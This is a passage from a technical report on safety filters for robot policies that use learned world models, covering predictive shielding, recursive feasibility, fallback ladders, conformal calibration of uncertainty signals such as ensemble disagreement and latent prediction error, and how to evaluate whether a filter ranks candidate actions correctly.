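Bastani's model predictive shielding checks only the state the robot is about to enter. It simulates one step of the learned policy and then up to $N$ steps of a backup policy. The state after the first step is "recoverable" if the backup can, without breaking a limit, bring the robot from there to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. If the state is recoverable, the robot executes the learned policy's action, and otherwise it executes the backup's. The test runs again at the next step, so the learned policy can regain control before the robot stops completely.

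Bastani tested this on a simulated cart and pole. He trained the learned policy on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length, it was always safe without a shield and travelled farther than the shielded version. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded version stayed safe throughout. The shield predicted motion using the exact equations, so this result doesn't show how it would perform with a learned model.

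The predictive safety filter searches for a backup plan instead of relying on a fixed backup policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, an earlier version of their paper on the filter, define it by the problem

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{prop}} - u_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in \mathbb{X},\quad u_i \in \mathbb{U},\quad x_N \in \mathcal{S}$$

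$u_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action, $f$ is the model, and $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ are the sets of states and actions within the limits. The terminal safe set $\mathcal{S}$ contains states where a known controller can keep the system safe from then on. The filter passes the proposed action unchanged if it can begin a safe plan, and otherwise returns the closest action that can.

In their simulation, a learning algorithm had to swing a pendulum up to 180 degrees without going past 185. It succeeded after eight attempts, with no violation, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. That model was a regression on nine simple terms, which is much easier to check than a network that predicts video.

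### Why a verified plan remains available

These designs rely on recursive feasibility, which means that if the filter can find a safe plan now, it can also find one at the next step. In the standard argument for this property, the terminal controller also keeps the state inside $\mathcal{S}$.

1. The filter finds $N$ actions that respect all the limits and end in $\mathcal{S}$.
2. The robot executes the first action and arrives at exactly the state that the model predicted.
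3. The other $N-1$ actions still lead to $\mathcal{S}$. Adding one action from the terminal controller gives a complete plan of $N$ actions.
4. The filter therefore has at least one safe plan at the next step, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

For example, suppose a cart moves at 2 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and is 4.5 m from an obstacle. The filter lets it drive on for one second because it could then brake to a stop within 2 m, half a metre before the obstacle. After that second, the cart is 2.5 m away. Driving on for another second would leave only 0.5 m of the 2 m it needs to stop, so the filter rejects that action. The cart instead carries out the rest of the earlier plan, which is to brake to a stop.

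The assumption in the second step fails with a learned model, because the robot arrives only near the predicted state. Suppose the brakes actually achieve only 0.75 m/s². The cart then needs 2.67 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 0.5 m/s. The error occurred a second earlier, when the filter approved an action after which no safe plan existed.

Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for such errors by tightening the limits, with a larger buffer for later steps in the plan. In the example, a filter designed for brakes of only 0.7 m/s² would have braked the cart at once. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability if the model's error stays within a known bound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with a model that estimates its own uncertainty, and checks whether the backup works across the whole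 range of likely outcomes.

For deep networks, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest using a single error bound if there is plenty of data for all states and actions, but a kitchen robot's training data won't cover every object and movement. The terminal safe set is also difficult, because a filter that works on latent states usually needs another learned network, such as one that estimates the safety value, to recognise a state where the robot can stay safe.

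A candidate chunk that passes the selection rule may not work as a backup plan, because it may end with the arm moving quickly towards a mug. A builder can borrow from model predictive shielding by rolling out the part of each chunk that the robot will execute, followed by a stop, and requiring the whole sequence to pass. The stop should then still be available at the next decision, provided the world model's predictions are accurate enough.

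### A ladder of fallbacks

Zhong, Liu and Wang combine several fallbacks in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. A learned world model ranks the candidates, and a separate shield with no learned parts decides which ones the robot may execute. The shield's eight checks include joint limits, collisions with mapped obstacles and whether the robot could still brake safely after the part of the chunk it executes. The ranking can't override the shield, so these checks still apply when the world model is wrong. None of the checks covers spilled contents, and the shield can miss a transparent obstacle or a person who steps in after the check.

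If no candidate passes, the robot works through four fallbacks in order:

1. It stops, using a braking manoeuvre that the developers verified in advance.
2. It reverses to the most recent state where at least one candidate passed.
3. It samples again with more candidates, more randomness and a shorter horizon.
4. It asks a person to take over by remote control and records the situation for later training.

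In this design, the robot continues until one of these options succeeds, but stopping is assumed to be always available. A builder therefore has to define when stopping is not enough, for instance when the robot has stood still for two seconds without finding a passing candidate.

Zhong, Liu and Wang ran 600 simulated episodes of LIBERO-Long, a set of long manipulation tasks, with each version:

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Human intervention | Fallback rate |
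|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Shield and perfect choice of candidate | 74% | 1% | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The shield prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often. Adding the ranking to the shield raised success by seven points, which is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.014). The full system's three-point lead over ranking alone could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.29). Even with a perfect choice of candidate, 26% of episodes did not succeed, which suggests the candidates often didn't include a good enough action.

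The results don't show how often the robot used each of the four fallbacks, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from stopping and how much from human help. This matters because, for one policy in Bolla's tests, fallbacks brought most of the safety gain. The paper also reports a 48% recovery rate for the ranking-only version, which never used a fallback, but doesn't explain what the rate measures there. No test used a real robot.

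### Handing control back to the policy

After a fallback, the frozen policy must continue from a state that may not appear in its training data. Suppose its demonstrations show an arm carrying a cup smoothly from a shelf to a sink. A retreat may leave the arm halfway between them with the cup at an odd angle. The policy may then propose poor action chunks, which the filter rejects, triggering the fallback again.

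If the robot simply stops, it can also get stuck in a loop, because the camera image hardly changes and the policy keeps generating the kinds of action chunks that the filter just rejected. The barrier filter from the bag experiments sometimes stalled because it had pushed the policy into unfamiliar situations. A filter that rejects candidates whenever several world models disagree can stall too.

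A good fallback ends in a state from which the policy can continue the task. Reversing to a state that the policy reached by itself is sensible, but the policy may then take the same route into the same problem. Drawing more varied samples or temporarily excluding the rejected route makes this less likely. The builder can also require several consecutive passing decisions before the policy regains control, to prevent rapid switching, and limit the number of fallbacks before the robot calls a person.

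### Counting incomplete episodes

A robot that never moves may cause no accidents, so the accident rate alone says little about a filter. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy sort every run into one of three outcomes:

- **Success:** the robot completes the task without a safety violation.
- **Failure:** a safety violation occurs, even if the robot completes the task.
- **Incompletion:** the robot causes no violation but doesn't complete the task.

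Every run falls into exactly one group, so the three rates add up to 100%. Zhong, Liu and Wang, however, report success, collision and stuck rates that add up to only 74% for their full system, and they don't say what happened in the remaining episodes. Episodes that needed human help should also be counted separately, because otherwise an operator's work can look like the robot's success.

The three rates also let readers weigh safety against usefulness. In the block-lifting test, the stricter SQRL filter led to 14 fewer failures but 70 more incompletions per 100 runs than the policy without a filter, so it is worth using only if a failure is more than five times as bad as an incompletion.

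## Handling errors in the world model

A fallback helps only if the filter triggers it, and the filter relies on the world model's predictions. If the model predicts that a cup will stay upright but the cup falls, neither the selection rule nor the fallback prevents the accident. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors can accumulate over a rollout and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

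### Errors grow along the rollout

If each predicted step adds at most $\varepsilon$ of new error and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the error after $H$ steps satisfies

$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

If a mug's predicted position picks up 1 mm of new error per step and $L = 1.1$, the error bound is 4.6 mm after four steps, 15.9 mm after ten and 57 mm after 20. Bolla's displacement limit is 5 mm, so from the fifth step on, the error alone could hide a violation.

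This is the worst case, in which all the errors point the same way. If the errors were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the total error after ten steps would have a standard deviation of 5.2 mm. But errors in a learned model often share a direction, as the optimism bias in robot world models shows.

The filter needs an estimate of the model's error in the current situation. Subtracting the bound from every margin doesn't work, because a buffer of 15.9 mm on a limit of 5 mm would reject even a candidate that moves nothing.

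### Selection favours overrated candidates

Suppose several candidates are equally safe and the errors in their predicted margins are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The candidate with the highest predicted margin is then likely to have a large positive error. On average, its predicted margin is too high by $1.5\sigma$ with ten candidates and by $2.5\sigma$ with 100.

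The selection rule ranks the passing candidates by reward rather than margin, but the threshold still selects on estimated margin. Suppose ten candidates all have a true margin of −0.10 and $\sigma$ is 0.10. Each has a 16% chance of passing a threshold of zero, so at least one passes in 82% of decisions. With 100 candidates, this is practically certain, and the robot almost never uses its fallback.

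To keep the chance of passing any of these unsafe candidates at 5%, the threshold would have to be 0.06 for one candidate, 0.16 for ten and 0.23 for 100. A builder who draws more candidates should therefore raise the threshold or calibrate it on whole decisions instead of single candidates.

In practice, the world model's errors are partly shared across rollouts, because all the rollouts start from the same latent state. A shared error doesn't affect the ranking of candidates, but it can raise every unsafe candidate's score above the safety filter's threshold at once.

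### From error rates to accidents

Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are unsafe, $f_a$ the share of unsafe candidates that the filter passes and $f_r$ the share of safe ones that it rejects. Then

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p f_a}{p f_a + (1-p)(1-f_r)}$$

If 20% of candidates are unsafe, and the filter accepts 5% of the unsafe ones and rejects 10% of the safe ones, then out of 1,000 candidates, 10 of the 200 unsafe ones and 720 of the 800 safe ones pass. About 1.4% of the accepted candidates are therefore unsafe. If the robot executes a random accepted candidate at each of 20 independent decisions, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 24%.

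The share of accepted candidates that are unsafe depends heavily on the state. Where 80% of the candidates are unsafe, the same filter passes 40 unsafe and 180 safe ones, so 18% of those accepted are unsafe. The filter's approval is therefore least reliable in the states where filtering matters most, even if its error rates stay the same.

### Disagreement between networks

One sign of a likely error is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Training pulls their predictions together where data is plentiful, but they tend to differ where it is scarce.

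This disagreement is not the same as real randomness. If a pushed mug sometimes falls and sometimes doesn't, more data won't make the outcome certain. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate the two with the Jensen–Rényi divergence. Each network $f_k$ outputs a normal distribution over the next latent state, and the score is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones:

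$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k)$$

For two networks with the same standard deviation $s$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the version of entropy that Seo and colleagues use gives

$$u = -\log\frac{1+e^{-\Delta^2/4s^2}}{2}$$

Suppose the two networks' predicted means for a mug's position differ by 4 mm. If each network has a standard deviation of 1 mm, the score is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. If each has a standard deviation of 10 mm, the score is only 0.02, because each network's predicted distribution covers both positions.

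### Setting the limit with conformal prediction

A builder still has to choose the threshold above which a score is too high. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from recorded examples, without assumptions about the model or the distribution of its errors.

Suppose that a team runs the robot 99 times and records one score per run. It sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest as the limit. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time. In general, for $N$ runs and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the limit is the score in position

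$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$$

A 5% rate needs at least 19 runs. With fewer, the position lies beyond the end of the list.

The rule assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Steps within a run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the last. Seo and colleagues therefore calculate one score per run, the level that only a small share $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ of its steps exceed, and apply the rule to these scores. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, at most a share $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ of the steps in a new run will exceed the limit.

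The calibration runs contain only familiar situations, since nobody can collect a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. The guarantee therefore caps false alarms but doesn't ensure that the limit will catch any minimum share of dangerous predictions.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues built, counts a high ensemble score as a failure in its own right. With $\epsilon$ for the calibrated limit and $\kappa$ for a positive scaling constant, its margin is

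$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

Training the safety value and safety policy on this margin makes them avoid states from which a known accident or an unreliable prediction is unavoidable. The safety policy therefore learns not to rely on escape routes that the world model hallucinates. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a simulated car drives into a region absent from the training data, and the world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

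That example also shows why the score has to depend on the action. The state after the jump looks ordinary, so a detector given only the predicted state is unlikely to flag it. In a test where the recordings contained no failures, a detector based on states alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A similar detector that also received the action reached 0.92, and UNISafe's ensemble reached 0.94. Raising the ensemble's limit by 0.3 reduced its balanced accuracy to 0.71, because the filter then detected only 43% of unsafe states.

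Seo and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Incompletion | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter without an ensemble | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with ordinary variance as its score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

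UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the plain latent filter, but it replaced five times as many actions. Using ordinary variance, which mixes disagreement with real randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the episodes unfinished.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 action sequences that had originally made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter. They caution that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

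### When the ensemble agrees and the rollout is wrong

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement tracks the error of a whole rollout. They trained Dreamer-type world models with an ensemble of five networks on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They rolled the models out for 50 steps, executed the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions.

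Disagreement was high at first from unfamiliar starting states but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the position error remained. Disagreement stayed low throughout from familiar states, even though the error grew. The models also systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave.

Berger and colleagues propose that the latent dynamics pull a rollout towards states that were common in training. The networks' predictions would then agree because the networks were trained on many such states, even though the real robot is in a different one. They base this explanation on two-dimensional projections of the rollouts and describe the evidence as qualitative. A comparison model that predicted joint positions directly became unstable when started from an unfamiliar state, and the disagreement in its predictions rose with its error.

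A filter should record the highest disagreement along the rollout rather than the final value. UNISafe's margin does this, since a single step over the limit makes the safety value negative. The margin does not protect against an error that builds up over steps that each look familiar.

### Measuring the error while the robot moves

The robot can check a prediction a moment later, when the next camera image arrives. The filter in *When World Models Lie* uses this feedback to decide how much to trust the next prediction. It starts with a trained world model, safety value $V$ and safety policy, and works as follows:

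1. Encode the new observation as a latent state $z_t$ and measure its distance from the state predicted one step earlier, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert_2$.
2. Set a radius $q_{t+1}$ from the errors recorded so far, with an upper limit $q_{\max}$.
3. Predict the next latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ for the policy's proposed action.
4. Within that radius of $\hat z_{t+1}$, search for the latent state with the lowest safety value:

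$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert_2 \,\le\, \min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})} V(z)$$

5. Execute the proposed action if $\bar V$ is above the threshold. Otherwise, let the safety policy act.

The search in step 4 uses gradient descent and moves the point back inside the radius whenever it leaves. If recent predictions were accurate, the radius is small and $\bar V$ is close to the ordinary value. The radius grows after a prediction error. A larger radius leads to an intervention only if dangerous states are nearby, so an error in open space may change nothing.

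The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 for data that changes over time. It takes the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the past errors and adjusts $\alpha_t$ after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 if it didn't (a hit). The arm experiments used a target miss rate $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a step size $\lambda$ of 0.05. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each hit raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring $\alpha_t$ to zero. The calculated radius is then infinite, so the upper limit applies.

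The upper limit on the radius comes from separate calibration runs, using the same run-level method as UNISafe. Without this limit, the search could reach latent states that match no physical situation. The filter starts each deployment with the radius at the limit, so it is most conservative before it has any feedback.

### What the coverage theorem guarantees

*When World Models Lie* includes a theorem about how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

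$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \lambda\Big(\alpha T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t\Big)$$

The left side can't grow without limit. When $\alpha_t$ falls to zero or below, the radius is infinite, so there is no miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. When it reaches 1 or more, every step counts as a miss and it falls. The average miss rate therefore differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$r_T = \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

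This holds for any sequence of errors, however the world changes. The upper limit on the radius adds another way to miss, which is an error larger than $q_{\max}$. Calibration keeps such errors to a share $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of the steps, in at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ of runs. Adding the two shares gives the theorem. Let $M_T$ be the share of the $T$ steps at which the error exceeds the radius in use, which is the smaller of $q_t$ and $q_{\max}$. In a new run, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$,

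$$M_T \le \alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+r_T$$

With the settings of the arm simulation ($\alpha = 0.2$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = 0.1$, $\alpha_{\text{cal}} = 0.05$), $r_T$ is $17/T$. The theorem's upper bound on the share of steps where the error exceeds the radius is then 47% over 100 steps and 32% over 1,000 steps. For runs shorter than 25 steps, the bound is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

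The theorem also limits only how often misses occur, so all of them could fall in the second before an accident. It does not cover the safety value, which can be wrong about a state inside the radius. The calibration part of the theorem assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and this can fail when the filter's interventions lead to recovery movements that nobody recorded. *When World Models Lie* therefore makes no formal claim of safety.

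The latent state itself can also be incomplete. If the encoder leaves out an obstacle, as one encoder did with the movable block in the maze experiment, the predicted and observed states can match perfectly while the robot drives into the obstacle.

### Watching the safety value instead

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the same update to a different error. Their method, ACoFi, first records the safety value $Q_t$ that the critic predicts for an action. After the next observation, it computes the value $R_t$ that the critic should have predicted, using the margin and the safety value of the new state:

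$$S_t = \max\{Q_t - R_t,\ 0\}$$

The scores count only outcomes that are worse than predicted. If these scores have been large, ACoFi requires a higher predicted value before it lets the task policy act. In the long run, at most a share $\alpha$ of steps can violate the value bound it calculates. This guarantee applies to the learned value, so it means little if that value is wrong.

In a simulated car task, the learned value fell too low on 1.2 of about 604 steps per run with a fixed-threshold filter, and on none with ACoFi. ACoFi used the safety policy on 22 steps, compared with 10 for the fixed threshold. With random disturbances to speed and steering, the value fell too low on 3.4 steps with the fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi.

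A harder driving task, with 1,000 steps per run, shows a larger cost:

| Filter | Steps with unsafe learned value | Steps under the safety policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 44 | 416 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

The car took far fewer unsafe steps with ACoFi than with the fixed threshold, at a similar level of intervention. However, both filters prevented the car from reaching most of its goals. The violations in the table are based on the learned value, the same quantity that ACoFi controls, rather than on actual collisions.

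### The slippery car

A car simulation in *When World Models Lie* shows how both of the other signals can fail. The world model learned from 1,500 runs on a normal surface. The test added a slippery zone in front of an obstacle, and the zone made the car 1.5 times as fast.

The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and a map of it showed no visible difference between the zone and its surroundings. All the networks had learned the normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because the critic had learned from the same wrong model and rated the new states as safer than expected. UNISafe, ACoFi and the plain latent filter all failed to prevent a collision.

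The car moved farther than predicted on entry, so the error between predicted and observed latent states rose sharply. The radius grew, the worst-case value dropped, and the safety policy steered away in time. This is a single constructed case, but it shows that agreement within an ensemble, or within a critic, is not evidence of accuracy.

### Tests on a simulated and a real arm

In the arm simulation, a diffusion policy had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 ended in failure. The plain latent filter sometimes intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. The filter based on latent error intervened earlier, and decoding its worst-case latent state produced an image of the vase toppling.

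With only the world model's natural errors, the latent-error filter had the fewest failures of the methods compared and a similar success rate. The researchers then created a mismatch, either by changing the time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or by delaying the observations by up to four steps. Under these conditions, the latent-error filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the plain filter. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar. The latent-error filter also left more episodes unfinished than it had without the mismatch, because the policy had not been trained to continue after an intervention.

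On hardware, an arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each of four filters ran on the same 120 recorded action sequences, which makes 480 runs. Half of the sequences had originally ended with the tomato in the bin and half with it outside, in equal numbers under three conditions:

- **Familiar motion:** all four filters prevented many of the failures.
- **A sudden, forceful throw:** the latent-error filter and UNISafe still prevented many failures, while ACoFi and the plain filter prevented few.
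- **Observations ten steps old:** the latent-error filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

The robot runs at 15 steps per second, so ten steps take two-thirds of a second. Delayed images look ordinary, which may explain why UNISafe's ensemble didn't react. The hardware test favours UNISafe in one respect, because a recorded sequence keeps moving after an intervention, while a live policy can stall.

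Latent error also gives false alarms. It jumped in the middle of one run because the tomato bounced unpredictably as the arm grasped the dustpan.

The filter looks one step ahead, so its radius describes one-step errors. A system that compares whole chunks of actions would have to adapt the method. For a ten-step rollout, the builder can store each prediction, compare it with the observation when that moment arrives, and keep a separate radius for each number of steps ahead. The robot gets this feedback only for chunks it executes, so a radius based on cautious chunks may be too small for a risky one.

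### Searching for plausible bad futures

These signals all address errors in the model. The filter can also be wrong when the generative model is correct, because one rollout shows only one of several possible outcomes. If a bag spills in 2% of the model's rollouts, ten random rollouts will all look safe 82% of the time.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for the bad outcome instead of waiting for it to turn up. With a fixed observation and action sequence, a video diffusion model's starting noise alone determines which future appears. StressDream changes this noise $\epsilon$ step by step to raise a score $C$:

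$$\epsilon_{i+1} = \epsilon_i + \eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon}\, C$$

A vision-language model supplies the first part of the score. The model receives the video and a description such as "the coffee beans spill", and this part is the log probability of the answer "yes" minus that of "no". To save computation, the method applies the gradient at the finished video directly to the noise instead of tracing it back through every denoising step.

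The second part of the score keeps the noise realistic by penalising noise with an unusual length, correlated values or an uneven frequency spectrum. The manipulation model uses 57,600 noise values, and a random vector of that size nearly always has a length within 2 of 240, the square root of 57,600. Without these penalties, the search can produce impossible videos.

*Naughty Dubins Car*, a page on the project's website, reports a test with a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses at random. Of 5,000 action sequences, 2,147 could lead into a forbidden region. StressDream detected 88.8% of those and correctly labeled 92.8% of the others as safe. Random sampling missed many more of the dangerous sequences.

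For manipulation, Seo, Veer and colleagues fine-tuned CtrlWorld on about 150 runs, including failures, for each of six tasks. They then gave it 100 action sequences that had failed in reality. Random sampling with the same computing budget predicted failure in 54% of cases, and StressDream in 94%. The test included no successful sequences, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Some examples are reassuring, though, such as one where the search produced a spill from an open bag of coffee beans but not from a closed one.

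The search can find only outcomes that the world model can generate. A driving model trained on data without collisions produced none, even under StressDream. "Plausible" therefore means plausible under the model, which may differ from what is physically possible.

Each predicted video takes several minutes to generate, so StressDream can't yet check candidates on a moving robot. Seo, Veer and colleagues used it to retrain π0.5, cutting the weight of demonstrations that failed in the steered videos from 1 to 0.1. Success rose from 39% to 71%, but this shows only that the search helps with fine-tuning, and the policy in this report is frozen. Someone building a filter around a frozen policy could use StressDream before deployment to find actions that pass the safety condition only by luck and add them to the calibration set.

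### Which signal to use

| Signal | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Cost in caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | Unfamiliar actions, before the robot executes them | Errors that all the networks share | Stalls in harmless but unfamiliar states; 8% of block episodes unfinished, against 1% |
| Latent prediction error (*When World Models Lie*) | A mismatch that already shows in the observations | The first surprise, and anything the encoder leaves out | More unfinished episodes after a mismatch, and a cautious start |
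| Error in the safety value (ACoFi) | Unexpected drops in the learned value | Errors that the critic learned from the world model | Safety policy active on 22 steps of about 600, against 10 |
| Search for bad futures (StressDream) | Rare outcomes that the model can generate | Outcomes absent from its training data | 7% of harmless sequences flagged in the car test |

The ensemble and the latent error complement each other best. The ensemble can reject an unfamiliar candidate before it is executed, and the latent error detects a changed surface or a delayed camera that the ensemble misses. Both can still miss a sudden accident if the earlier observations gave no warning of it.

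Combining signals also increases false alarms. If three independent checks each reject 5% of safe candidates, together they reject about 14%. Two independent checks that each pass 5% of unsafe candidates would together pass only 0.25%. But checks that rely on the same world model and encoder often miss the same unsafe candidates, so a builder has to measure the combined rate on recorded failures.

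## Testing whether the filter picks safe actions

Error rates on recorded failures can make a filter look better than it is. The recordings come from many situations, some much more dangerous than others, and a filter can get most of them right just by recognising the dangerous situations. To pick a safe action, however, it must tell apart several candidate actions at the same state.

### Detecting danger and ranking actions

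The usual measure of detection is AUROC, here the chance that a random unsafe candidate gets a higher risk score $r$ than a random safe one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{unsafe}} > r_{\text{safe}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{unsafe}} = r_{\text{safe}})$$

AUROC is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Pooled AUROC compares candidates from all the recorded decisions. Within-decision AUROC compares only candidates from the same decision and averages the results over decisions, so it measures how well the model ranks candidates within a state. It can use only contested decisions, which have both safe and unsafe candidates.

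With invented scores from two models:

| State | Candidate | Outcome | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup next to the gripper | 1 | Unsafe | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cup next to the gripper | 2 | Unsafe | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Cup next to the gripper | 3 | Safe | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Empty table | 4 | Safe | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Empty table | 5 | Safe | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Empty table | 6 | Safe | 0.30 | 0.90 |

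The table contains eight pairs of an unsafe and a safe candidate. Model A orders seven of them correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.875. Next to the cup, however, it orders only one of two pairs correctly and gives the lowest risk score to candidate 1, which hits the cup. Model B has a pooled AUROC of only 0.25, but it orders both pairs next to the cup correctly and gives the lowest risk score there to a safe candidate.

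Model B would still make a poor filter, because any threshold that passes candidate 3 and rejects candidate 1 also rejects every candidate on the empty table. A filter with a fixed threshold needs both abilities, but pooled AUROC measures only one of them.

In a realistic test set, very few pairs of an unsafe and a safe candidate action come from the same decision. Suppose a team records 1,000 decisions with 16 candidates each. Half the candidates are unsafe at 100 of these decisions, and all are safe at the other 900. Of the 12.16 million pairs, only 6,400, or about 0.05%, come from the same decision.

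Pooled AUROC can also change when the model stays the same. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, give the example of a checker that always correctly identifies whether a maths answer has the required format. Its AUROC for predicting a fully correct answer fell from 0.922 to 0.519 after the policy learned the format, because nearly all the remaining wrong answers were in the right format. An unchanged safety model's score could change similarly if a robot team changes its policy or mix of tasks.

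Low prediction error is also an unreliable guide to ranking. Little in a scene moves within half a second, so a model that always predicts no change has a low average error but gives every candidate the same score. In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict changes in the latent state instead of the whole next state. They also trained it so that another network could recover the action from its predictions. In difficult versions of a simulated cube task, the combination raised the planning success rate from 3.7% to 52.0%. Predicting changes alone gave 34.7%, and action recovery alone gave 14.4%. Across several models, neither prediction error nor rank correlation over all candidates matched the order of success rates. The gap between the real outcomes of a model's top-ranked candidates and the best outcomes available was a closer guide.

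### A filter with an exact world model

Bolla measured detection and ranking separately for robot safety. The reference filter used an exact copy of the simulator as its world model, so no other model could better predict the outcomes of the same candidates. Each filtered run was paired with an unfiltered run that had the same task, object layout and sampling noise. In the table, an episode is "fixed" if only the filtered run was safe and "broken" if only the unfiltered run was safe.

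| Policy | Benchmark | Pairs | Gain in safety rate, points (95% interval) | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | 11.5 (7.8 to 15.8) | 46 | 0 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 200 | 23.5 (17.5 to 29.5) | 50 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 12.6 (9.6 to 15.6) | 64 | 1 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10 | 500 | 23.0 (19.0 to 27.2) | 122 | 7 |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 14.8 (11.8 to 17.8) | 74 | 0 |
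| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus-Spatial | 210 | 15.7 (11.0 to 20.5) | 33 | 0 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus-10 | 210 | 25.7 (20.0 to 31.9) | 55 | 1 |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa, three tasks | 107 | 30.8 (23.4 to 39.3) | 33 | 0 |

The gains range from 11.5 to 25.7 points on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus, which perturbs the same tasks. The gain on RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, is larger but less reliable. One task, which Bolla chose after an exploratory run, supplied 24 of the 33 fixed episodes, and the policy rarely succeeded at two of the three tasks.

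Even with an exact model, filtering raised the safety rate of π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 only from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of episodes were still unsafe.

### How well learned models ranked the candidates

Bolla then trained six safety critics, networks that estimate the risk of a violation directly, on simulator labels for all 16 candidate actions at each of 46,202 decisions. Five received the candidate action along with object positions, images or the policy's internal features, and their pooled AUROC was between 0.778 and 0.864. The sixth received only the state, so it could not distinguish between candidates, but it also scored 0.864.

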